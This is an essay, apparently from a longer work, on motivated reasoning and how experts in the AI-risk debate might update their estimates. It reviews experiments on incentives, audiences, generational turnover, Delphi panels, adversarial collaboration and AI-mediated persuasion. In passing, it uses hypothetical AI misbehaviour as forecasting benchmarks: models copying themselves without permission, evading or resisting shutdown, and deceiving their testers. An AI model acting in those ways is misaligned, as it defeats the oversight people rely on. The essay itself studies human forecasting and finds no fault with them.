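Some researchers have paid people for correct answers, to see whether they would still favour their own side. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, considers Khanna and Sood's study the best of these. It offered people money for reading gun-control data correctly, and the payments reduced political bias among the most numerate participants. Other teams found that payments narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual quiz questions. One of them concluded that the parties may disagree about facts less than surveys suggest, because some people give their party's answer without believing it.

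Kahan objects that paying people to answer correctly gives them a different goal. Nobody pays ordinary citizens to be right about gun control, so he thinks their unpaid answers show how they really think. This objection is weaker for AI specialists, since Kahan himself says that professionals have reasons to be accurate that citizens lack.

Payments for accuracy are also better at exposing insincere answers than sincere bias. Felix believes his 4.8%, so a prize gives him little reason to change it, though it might make him recheck his reasoning. If paying people closed the gap between the AI camps, some of them had probably been giving their side's answer without believing it, or not thinking hard. If the gap stayed the same, they could all be reasoning honestly, or they could be sincerely biased.

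A prize for predicting extinction would be useless because nobody could collect it if the prediction came true. Researchers could instead pay for accuracy on twenty questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a named evaluator will report that a model copied itself without permission. They would pay half of each camp according to their Brier scores and the other half a fixed fee. If the camps' average forecasts differed by 10 percentage points under the fixed fee, and individuals' averages had a standard deviation of 12 points, the researchers would need about 720 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that paying for accuracy halved the gap.

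### Changing who will see the answer

If people fear their colleagues' reactions, their answers should depend on who will read them. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that their estimate will stay secret and others that their community will see it under their name. The closest experiment may be one by Toby Bolsen and colleagues, which Druckman and McGrath describe. Participants read about an American energy law that Democrats, Republicans or nobody endorsed. Some also read that they would have to justify their position on the law, and others that they would have to justify their party affiliation. Those who expected to justify their position ignored the endorsements. The others supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did.

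The experiment changed what people had to justify but not their audience. Druckman and McGrath note that asking people to defend their party may also have encouraged them to cheer for it, whatever they privately thought. Changing the audience would leave the same ambiguity if researchers only compared public answers with secret ones. Felix, who has persuaded himself, would give the same answer in public and in secret, while someone who understates her worry in public, as in the simple model of reporting, would give different answers.

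Borrowing Little and Nunnari's idea of order would help here. All participants would read the same new evidence about AI. Some would learn before reading who would see their estimate, and others only afterwards:

| | Audience revealed after reading | Audience revealed before reading |
|---|---|---|
| Secret answer | Neither reading nor reporting under pressure | Neither reading nor reporting under pressure |
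| Own community sees it | Only reporting under pressure | Reading and reporting under pressure |

If the two public groups differed from the secret groups by the same amount, people would mainly be adjusting what they said. If the difference were larger when people knew the audience before reading, the pressure would probably have changed how they read the evidence. Asking everyone for a final secret estimate would help confirm this, because a changed belief should persist when nobody is watching.

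The sample size needed depends on how much people's estimates vary. Leaders' estimates at the 2026 summit suggest that a typical person's odds differ from the group's by a factor of three or four. Asking for a first estimate beforehand would remove much of that variation. About 125 people from one camp might then be enough to detect an audience effect that changed the odds by a factor of 1.5. Detecting a difference of that size between the early and late announcements would take about 500 people.

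People may not believe a promise of secrecy, especially in a small field where everyone knows everyone. An audience can also make them think harder, which would change their answers even if they had no wish to conform. A study should therefore include another group of participants who expect readers whose views on AI they don't know.

### Holding people to their own predictions

Another test would use predictions by participants in the 2023 study of how they would react to events before 2030. The study's 2024 report gives the example of a sceptic who put the risk at 1%, and said it would rise to 3.37% if a particular crux came true and fall to 0.41% if it did not. The sceptic must have given the crux about a 20% chance, since 20% × 3.37% + 80% × 0.41% is about 1%. The implied likelihood ratios, which measure how strong the sceptic considered the evidence, are about 3.5 if the crux came true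 and 0.4 if it did not.

This largely removes the difficulty with Felix and Grace. Nobody has to decide how much the event ought to matter, because each participant has already done so, before knowing whether the answer would be welcome. Tetlock held his political experts to their own stated expectations in much the same way. Once the question resolves, researchers can calculate how much of the promised change took place:

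share of promised change = log(new odds / old odds) / log(promised odds / old odds)

If the event happened, the share would be 57% if the sceptic moved to 2%, but only 15% if the sceptic moved to 1.2%. But a shortfall alone might only mean that the sceptic is slow to change any estimate. If identity protection is the cause, sceptics should fall further short after alarming news than after reassuring news, and worried participants should do the opposite.

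Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried something similar with 2,000 Americans and nine political issues. For example, some participants learned that, according to NASA, 19 of the previous 20 years had been the hottest on record, and then gave their views on climate change. Others said what their views would be if they learned this, and a third group gave their views without being told the fact. On average, people who considered the fact hypothetically said it would change their views, but people who actually learned it gave much the same answers as the third group. People changed their views least when the fact did not suit their politics.

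This is impressive evidence that people overestimate their own open-mindedness, but part of the difference could come from the questions. The hypothetical group considered three different values of each fact in turn, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. The participants also rated their agreement on a five-point scale rather than giving probabilities, so the result is little help in estimating how far short an AI forecaster might fall.

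Lilley and Wheaton also found that making a prediction changes how people answer later. At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true facts and gave their actual views. They largely kept to their earlier answers on the question they had already considered, but showed almost as much bias as other people on a closely related one. A week later, some of the bias had returned on the first question too. A sceptic who remembers predicting that they would say 3.37% may therefore say it to be consistent. The organisers should also ask a related question that nobody made a prediction about, such as the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI without dying out.

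Other events are a more serious confound. A participant from 2023 who answers in 2030 will have seen seven years of AI progress, new laws and changes in public opinion. If the crux came true but the sceptic stayed at 1%, other reassuring news might have offset its effect. The event may also turn out milder or more alarming than the sceptic had imagined. People can also be bad at predicting their own reactions, as some worried participants were in 2023.

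A new study could largely separate the effect of one result from the effect of other news. An evaluator such as METR could share its findings with a forecasting panel shortly before publication. Panel members would first say how each possible result would change their estimates. A random half would then see the findings, and everyone would give a new estimate, so other news would affect both halves equally. Suppose people had promised a change as large as the sceptic's, and unrelated changes in their odds were typically a factor of a little over two. A study of about 50 people from one camp would then have an 80% chance of detecting that they had moved only half as far as promised. Comparing the shortfall after welcome and unwelcome news would take about 200 people, spread over at least two results.

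### What proof of a motive would be worth

A bias can be real and worth correcting but too small to decide the dispute. Suppose one of these experiments found that safety researchers give too little weight to reassuring evidence, and that this had doubled their odds of catastrophe. For someone who now puts the risk at 25%, correcting for the bias would change the odds from 1 to 3 to 1 to 6, or 14%. That is still more than a hundred times the odds that the typical sceptic gave at the end of the 2023 study. If a similar bias had halved the sceptics' odds, correcting for it would raise their final median from 0.12% to 0.24%.

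Finding a bias in one camp would also be no evidence about an untested camp. The Cultural Cognition Project describes a "magic motivated reasoning mirror", in which commentators see other people's biases clearly and their own views as pure analysis. Researchers who study bias are susceptible too, and Druckman and McGrath admit that they may have looked for ambiguous evidence because it suited their argument.

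Proof of a motive is a good reason to rely less on a person's bare estimate, because it partly reflects what they wanted to believe. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the person's arguments and experiments, which other people can check. If a safety researcher who badly wants to be proved right reports that a model resisted shutdown, a sceptic can run the same test.

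## Generational turnover as a route to change

A field's average opinion can change even if no member changes their mind, because people leave and others join. Max Planck, the German physicist who began quantum theory, thought science usually progressed this way. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. Scholars call this Planck's principle.

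Planck claimed both that older scientists resist new ideas and that fields change when their leading figures go. Either could be true without the other. A stubborn old professor does little harm if everyone ignores him, and an open-minded one can still hold a field back if younger people are afraid to contradict her.

Planck's own experience was a poor example of generational turnover. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, which won general acceptance in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was fourteen years older.

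### Age and new ideas

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how British scientists received the theory of evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The great majority had accepted evolution by 1869, and among them age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The few who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average than those who had.

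A study of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal. In 1995, Levin, Stephan and Walker published another test of Planck's principle, the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) lists their study and Hull's among those that gave the idea little support.

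The first geologists to accept that continents move tended to be older, the reverse of the expected pattern. Until the 1960s most geologists believed that continents stayed where they were. Peter Messeri traced when 96 North American earth scientists began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who had started by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than the rest. The age gap narrowed and then reversed only after 1966, when strong evidence had made the idea respectable. According to the physicist James Trefil, the whole field changed its view in less than five years once the data were overwhelming, which is much faster than one generation replaces another.

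Messeri argued that adopting a heretical theory can damage a career, so people with secure positions are best placed to adopt it first. Once the theory becomes respectable, the risk passes and younger scientists adopt it more readily. If he is right, age matters partly because it affects the social risk of changing one's mind.

These histories all concern theories that scientists eventually accepted. If older scientists had permanently suppressed a good theory, nobody would have studied how quickly people accepted it, so the record probably understates the damage resistance can do.

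Age has a clearer influence on what scientists work on. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019), an analysis of 20 million biomedical articles, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. The University of Pittsburgh (2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists, whose work became less likely to displace earlier research as they aged and more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. For each year a scientist aged, the average paper they cited was about a month older. That is only two and a half years over a thirty-year career, which hardly suggests that scientists stay attached to the ideas of their youth. But older scientists also got younger colleagues to cite older work, both in their own laboratories and when reviewing papers, so some habits can continue after the scientists who started them are gone.

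### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's claim about fields. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts to map the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists had survived.

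After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Within about five years, the increase made up for the loss. The new papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

Most of the subfield's growth came from people who had not been very active in it before, and rivals from within it did not take over. These new contributors weren't necessarily beginners. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

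The stars apparently hadn't kept these outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. When a star with more citations than the median died, non-collaborators' papers increased by about 13%. When a less-cited star died, they increased by about 4%, which could easily be chance.

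Collaborators may have continued to discourage outsiders. The increase was smaller in subfields where collaborators held a larger share of the funding, and there was no clear increase where more of them had sat on grant panels. This evidence is only correlational, and subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

The study supports Planck's claim about fields better than his claim about age. Star scientists who died relatively young accounted for most of the effect, and the deaths of older ones made little difference. The results also don't show that anyone changed their mind. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, not beliefs, and the newcomers seem to have moved from other topics without publishing more overall. Established researchers could have kept their opinions while people with different ones arrived.

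### Separating changed minds from changed members

Researchers can calculate how much of a change in a field's average comes from each source. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, adapted a method from evolutionary biology for this purpose. Let *M* be the average estimate at the start, *N* the average among newcomers, *L* the average among people who leave, and *d* the average change among those who stay. Then

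*R* × change in average = *i*(*N* − *M*) − *e*(*L* − *M*) + *rd*

where *i*, *e* and *r* are the numbers of newcomers, leavers and stayers, each divided by the field's original size, and *R* is its new size divided by its original size.

Suppose the members of a field estimate the risk from AI at 5% on average. The field then doubles in size, the newcomers average 10%, and no existing member leaves or changes their mind. Then *R* is 2, *i* is 1, and the change is (10 − 5)/2, or 2.5 percentage points. The average rises to 7.5%, which a newspaper could misreport as individual experts becoming more worried.

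All three sources can contribute at once. For example, a field might start with 1,000 people whose estimates average 5%. A hundred of them, averaging 2%, retire. The other 900 raise their estimates by an average of one percentage point, and 1,000 newcomers arrive with an average of 10%.

| Source of the change | Effect on the average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newcomers | +2.6 |
| People leaving | +0.2 |
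| Stayers changing their minds | +0.5 |
| Total | +3.3 |

The average rises to 8.3%, and about a seventh of the increase comes from people changing their views. Only a survey that followed the same people and recorded who joined or left could measure that share.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of more than 23,000 works of fiction in English from 1850 to 1940. Turnover among authors mattered more than individual authors changing their topics, and the arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of the departure of old ones. The same may not hold for science, because experiments can give scientists a reason to change their minds that novelists don't have.

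Turnover could also leave the camps on AI as far apart as ever. If safety researchers and sceptics each recruit people who already share their camp's average estimate, and the people who leave are also typical of their camp, the first two terms of the equation are zero for both. Sorting makes this fairly likely, so each community could replace all its members without changing its average estimate.

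### Age and seniority in the AI debate

There is little evidence that younger AI researchers are more worried than older ones. In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task. That question was about timing, not danger, but older researchers might have been expected to be slower to change their views on it.

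The same survey allows a rough test of turnover. Its median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of such AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was also 5%. Between the two surveys, annual submissions to NeurIPS rose about fivefold, from roughly 2,500 to 12,300. The number of researchers probably grew more slowly, because many people now submit several papers, but a large share of those working in 2023 must have been new. If the newcomers had much higher estimates, the median should have risen. However, the 2023 survey covered more conferences, and 5% is a convenient round number that could hide small shifts.

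Junior people around AI safety tend to give high estimates of AI risk, but so do the field's leaders. According to Samuel Marks, concern at Anthropic increases with seniority. If so, rapid hiring could lower the average estimate there even if nobody became less concerned.

The best-known individual cases also count against a simple effect of age. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had similar careers, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and saw the same systems improve. In 2023, Hinton, aged 75, and Bengio, aged 59, publicly changed their minds and became alarmed about AI risk. LeCun, who was 62, stayed confident.

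Hinton and Bengio fit Messeri's account of senior scientists who are secure enough to hold an unpopular view. LeCun was just as secure but did not change his view, so security may have made changing easier but did not cause it. He may also have judged the evidence correctly. Planck was writing about truths that were eventually accepted, but nobody yet knows which side of this dispute is right.

Prominent people could still influence the debate by discouraging others from challenging them, as the star scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied seem to have done. A young researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about extinction, or that LeCun is wrong to dismiss it, might choose another topic. If either man withdrew from the debate, people with different ideas might enter it. This is speculative, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure.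 Machine learning depends on a few companies with enormous computers, so a newcomer's chance to enter the field may depend more on an employer's permission than on whether a famous rival has left.

Turnover among superforecasters could work differently, because forecasters join the group by scoring well in tournaments. Those who expected rapid AI progress have recently had an advantage on questions about AI. If tournaments include enough of these questions, the next group of superforecasters will probably expect faster progress than the last, though not necessarily a higher risk of extinction.

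### How long it takes

Suppose a field stays the same size and 3% of its members retire each year, which fits a career of about 33 years. If existing members estimate AI risk at 5% on average, their replacements estimate it at 10% on average, and nobody changes their estimate, the field's average would take about 23 years to reach 7.5%.

Many forecasters expect powerful AI sooner than that. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a good deal. The leaders at the 2026 summit and the experts on the LEAP panel gave later median dates for artificial general intelligence, a somewhat different milestone. Starting from the end of 2026, the table shows how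 far the average would have risen by the end of each year. The last column assumes the field doubles every three years and nobody retires.

| Whose forecast | Year | Average in a field of constant size | Average in a field that doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Summit leaders | 2033 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| LEAP experts | 2050 | 7.6% | 10.0% |

Growth changes a field much faster than retirement does, but no field could double every three years until 2050, because it would end up 256 times as large. Newcomers would also take years to gain influence. When a field doubles in three years, half its members are new, but the older half still run most of the laboratories and decide whom to hire. Both columns also assume that newcomers are twice as worried as existing members, and the surveys provide no good evidence for this.

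A new generation could have considerable influence before artificial general intelligence arrives if the LEAP experts' date is right, but nearly everyone who now works on the question will still be working on it if the AI Futures Project is right. People in a few important posts can be replaced much sooner, and a new president or chief scientist might change policy within months without persuading their predecessor. But for safety researchers and superforecasters to agree by 2027, or even by 2033, most of the change in opinion would have to come from people already in those groups.

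## Exchange formats that make updating cheaper

Most of the people who would have to agree about AI in the next few years are already in the field, and many have positions to defend. Organisers of a discussion can't make them fair-minded, but they can make it easier to change an estimate. Someone who changes an estimate may lose face in front of colleagues, look inconsistent, or seem to concede a point to the other side. Different formats reduce different risks, and most lose something useful in the process.

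### Anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The experts never meet and can't see who changed their answers, so they can change their own without losing face.

The MIT study of 24 kinds of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used this method. In September 2025, 272 experts gave their first ratings. They could revise them in October and November, after seeing how the whole panel had answered and reading unsigned comments. On the risk that AI pursues its own goals, some comments warned of rapid catastrophe, and others said that current systems have no real goals. Participants could consider each argument without knowing which camp it came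 from.

The experts came closest to agreement on who was most vulnerable to the risks and who was most responsible for reducing them, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, though the results of the 2023 study give little support to that idea.

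Every round was anonymous, so the study can't show how much anonymity helped. A 1955 experiment gives some idea. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines after learning of wrong answers that seemed to come from other participants. Students who answered from separate cubicles copied the wrong answers less often than students who sat face to face, but they still copied some. Anonymity reduces the wish to be accepted, but people still treat others' answers as evidence.

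Anonymity also hides who has changed their mind. The worried participants in 2023 thought that respected safety researchers becoming less worried would be among the most informative things they could learn. Organisers could publish how many people in each profession had changed their views, though in a small field this might identify individuals.

Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views tend to drop out first, a panel can appear to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can avoid this mistake by comparing the first and last answers of the same people.

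### Writing estimates down first

Deutsch and Gerard found that students who wrote down their own answer before learning the others' conformed much less, even when they expected to throw the paper away. A private estimate before a discussion should protect people from drifting towards the group's view, and a second one afterwards can reveal a change that someone would not admit aloud. This takes a few minutes. People may start to defend a number once they have written it down, though, so it seems sensible for only the organisers to see it.

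People can also write down in advance which events would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such events for the debate about AI risk. An expert names an event that would strongly affect their estimate, then considers what would matter next if it happened and if it did not. This produces a branching set of forecasting questions.

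Suppose a sceptic has written that she would raise her estimate of AI risk from 1% to 5% if evaluators found a model that could evade shutdown. If they find one, she will look inconsistent if she stays at 1%. If she moves to 5%, she is keeping a promise, and her colleagues can hardly accuse her of giving in to pressure.

The conditions attached to such promises can be met sooner than forecasters expect, as happened in a study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In 2025 the organisers and the biosecurity group SecureBio found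 that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists, years before most of the experts had expected it. The experts' own conditional forecasts therefore gave them a reason to raise their risk estimates several times over.

The method only covers events that someone anticipated. Lilley and Wheaton also found that people overestimate how much they will change. A cautious participant can protect herself by promising almost nothing.

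### Who makes the argument

Accepting an argument can seem disloyal because of who usually makes it. In 2010, Kahan and his colleagues tested this on about 1,500 Americans, using a proposal to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Participants read arguments for and against the proposal from fictional experts, whose photographs and book titles suggested their cultural values. When the experts took the sides people would expect, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed more about the vaccine's risks. When the experts swapped sides, the two groups disagreed less.

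Kahan recommends what he calls pluralistic advocacy, in which people with varied values argue each side, so that neither position belongs to one group. On an AI panel, a superforecaster who puts the risk at 10% could present the case for worry, and a safety researcher who puts it at 2% could present the case against. Listeners could then accept an unwelcome argument without siding with outsiders. But such speakers are rare, and their colleagues may see them as defectors. A panel of dissenters also gives a misleading picture of what each community thinks, so organisers should say how typical the speakers are.

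Another option is to hide which camp people belong to. Douglas Guilbeault, Joshua Becker and Damon Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, asked 2,400 people to use a NASA graph to forecast the amount of Arctic sea ice. Liberals and conservatives who exchanged estimates in mixed groups became more accurate, and the gap between them disappeared. When participants could see party logos or one another's politics, they learned less and the gap remained. The arguments about sea ice had not changed, so this is good evidence that labels alone can hinder learning.

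The 2023 study on AI did nearly the opposite. Its organisers recruited people as worried or sceptical and paired them with opponents, and Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests that having a side to argue can itself bias people. Metaculus held a two-day workshop with a more promising format, in which its professional forecasters and subject experts evaluated policies for reducing AI risk together. A joint task gives people less to defend than a debate does. But it may also let them avoid the question they disagree on most, and nobody is responsible for making the best case for either side.

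Participants can also take turns summarising the other side's view until the other side accepts the summary. This lets someone state an unwelcome argument well without seeming to endorse it. Participants in the 2023 study did this on their video calls, and afterwards most understood their opponents' reasons but kept roughly their old estimates. The exercise takes hours and mainly helps when people disagree because they have misunderstood each other.

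### Designing the test together

Agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result is a fairly easy concession, since neither side has lost anything yet. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) show how this can work in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. Some of them had argued that conservatives hold beliefs more rigidly than liberals, others that both sides are about equally rigid, and others that extremists on both sides are the most rigid.

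They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and each adversary rated all of them. Only one measure, how far people change a belief when they see evidence, survived everyone's objections. They then tested political statements and sources on 2,012 people and kept sources that the left and right trusted about equally. A colleague who had not led research for any of the three positions analysed the data.

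In two studies with a total of 6,181 participants, people rated how accurate a statement was, read evidence for it and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, liberals moved towards the evidence by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, and conservatives by 17.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less. These differences are small compared with how far both sides moved. Political identity seems to do very little to stop people updating when they read evidence from a source they have no particular reason to distrust.

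The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of the effects but had decided not to set in advance how large a difference would matter. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are equally rigid could both count the results as support. An AI collaboration should agree on a threshold beforehand, for example that a training method counts as dangerous if it makes models deceive their testers in more than 5% of trials.

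In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to make adversarial collaboration easier. The two camps disagreed about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. The models sorted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, so neither camp had to work from its opponents' draft. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the group was also a minority where the participants lived. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

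This case is encouraging, but Mellers and colleagues did not compare it with a collaboration without AI, and they studied a question that two experiments could answer. A critic in Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) complains that adversarial collaborations are rare and usually end with a call for more research. The critic would like AI to declare a winner, but in disputes about AI risk, each camp would want to know who had built that AI.

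Recruitment is another obstacle. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* made its proposal on an effective altruist forum, where one reader replied that few capable sceptics would care enough to take part. Another recalled that many teams had dropped out of an earlier adversarial collaboration contest. Sceptics who think a danger is imaginary have a good reason not to spend months on it, and paying them would probably help more than appealing to their open-mindedness.

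### Talking to an AI

A person who concedes a point to a chatbot doesn't lose face in front of a peer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met psychological needs and that evidence would not change them.

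Later tests suggest that the facts mattered more than the absence of a human opponent. In *Just the Facts*, a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers varied how the AI argued. It remained persuasive under most instructions, but not when told to avoid factual evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well. But an unknown expert isn't a colleague who might tell others, so this doesn't show what would happen if people had to concede in front of their own community.

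In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models filled their replies with information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A format that makes it easier for people to change their minds can therefore also lead them to do so for bad reasons.

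Two AI advisers who argue against each other may be safer than one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They judged more accurately, and with better-founded confidence, after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one. Part of this benefit may come simply from hearing someone argue for the right answer, which happened in every debate but only half the time with a single adviser.

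These findings are only a rough guide to conversations about AI risk. A chatbot can look up whether claims about vaccines are true, but the camps on AI mostly disagree about causes and the future. An AI system is also an awkward source of advice on whether AI is dangerous, since its developer has a financial interest in the answer.

### AI forecasts as a third party

People could also move towards an AI's forecast without conceding anything to a rival. A public dashboard shows such forecasts from the four language models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in September 2026. The models search the web each week, choose what to read, and give probabilities with short reasons and their main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard reports the median of their probabilities.

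The table sets the dashboard's first forecasts of an AI catastrophe beside those of the LEAP experts, who had answered a similar question:

| By the end of | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Both camps would find the last figure uncomfortable, and each has a respectable reason to reject it. Worried people can point out that AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress. Sceptics can reply that the models learned from a lot of writing about AI disasters. They can also cite *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, whose argument would apply to a machine's estimate as much as to a person's. Alexander thinks it is easy to persuade rationalists and effective altruists to take forecasts seriously, and much harder to persuade politicians. That is probably true in general,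 but rationalists and effective altruists may be harder to persuade when a forecast suggests that their main cause is less urgent than they thought.

The models are also weaker at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does and are among the most important questions here. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. This is a reason for caution about the Forecasting Research Institute's finding, shown on the dashboard, that the models' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed faster AI progress over the next six months.

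Researchers could test whether people trust AI forecasts consistently by asking how much weight they would give one before they see it. If people then reduced that weight only when the forecast was unwelcome, that would be evidence of bias. Researchers would also have to specify how to average the forecast with the person's own estimate. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% agrees to give a tenth of the weight to an AI forecast, which turns out to be 12.3%. Averaging the probabilities would take her to 1.3%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds would take her only to 0.19%. With the same weight, someone who started at 20% would end at about 19% under either method.

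### Two methods that weakened on replication

In self-affirmation, people write about a personal value, such as family or friendship, before they read something threatening. In theory, someone who feels secure has less need to defend a belief. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that this made people more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment. But *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons et al., 2022) combined several teams' tests of different versions, which had little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs. The exercise is harmless, but there is little reason to expect it to help with AI. A safety researcher may realistically worry that changing her mind would lose her the respect of her colleagues, and writing about her family would not remove that worry.

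The other method is to ask people to explain, step by step, how a policy they support would work. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that people who tried this noticed how little they knew and became more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three attempts to replicate the finding, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Participants said they understood less than they had thought, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

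The replications also confirmed that people become more attached to a belief when they justify it. Delphi panels usually ask participants for their reasons, so they may have this effect too. Organisers could ask participants for the best arguments both for and against their own estimates.

### When agreement comes too easily

When people lose nothing by changing an estimate, they may move towards the group's view just because others hold it. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers. Students who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

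A panel on AI risk could converge without anyone learning a new fact about AI. Suppose its members see the average estimate after each of the first two rounds and move a third of the way towards it each time. The average stays the same, but the spread of their estimates falls to 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, of what it was. A reader would see that the panel's disagreement had more than halved.

Sharing estimates helped in the sea-ice experiment, so it is not always harmful. But the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell learning from conformity. Nobody can do that for forecasts of extinction by 2100, so a panel should also forecast questions that resolve within a year or so, and should keep some members from seeing what the others think.

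### A panel that measures the social cost

An AI risk panel could combine these formats and measure the pressure they are meant to reduce. Its organisers would recruit from at least two communities, such as safety researchers and superforecasters, but would not divide participants into teams or mention camps. All participants would agree in advance that their later answers might appear under their names.

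| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Secret start | Participants estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and of ten events in the coming year. They say how four possible findings would change their main estimate, and how colleagues would react if it changed tenfold. |
| 2. Random audience | Half learn that their community will see their next answers with their names. The other half learn that only a code number will appear. |
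| 3. Reading | Everyone reads the same new evidence and the same arguments, by people from several communities on each side. Each side has approved the other's summary of its case. |
| 4. First answer | Participants give a new estimate, the best reason for it and the best reason against it. |
| 5. Random feedback | Half of each group see the panel's estimates and an AI forecast. The other half see only more written reasons. |
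| 6. Second answer | Participants estimate again, for the same audience as before. |
| 7. Secret finish | Everyone gives a final estimate that only an outside statistician can see. |

The difference between named and anonymous participants at stage 4 is the effect of having an audience. Suppose the safety researchers start at 25%, which is also their community's norm. After reading some reassuring evidence, the anonymous ones average 14%, a drop of 11 points, and the named ones average 20%, a drop of 5. Having an audience has then reduced the reported change by more than half.

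This would also supply a number that the simple model of reporting lacks. If the anonymous answers are sincere, the named researchers privately believe 14%, face a norm of 25% and say 20%. The model then gives

20 = (14*a* + 25*c*) / (*a* + *c*)

so *c* = 1.2*a*. On average, these researchers would mind standing out 1.2 times as much as being insincere.

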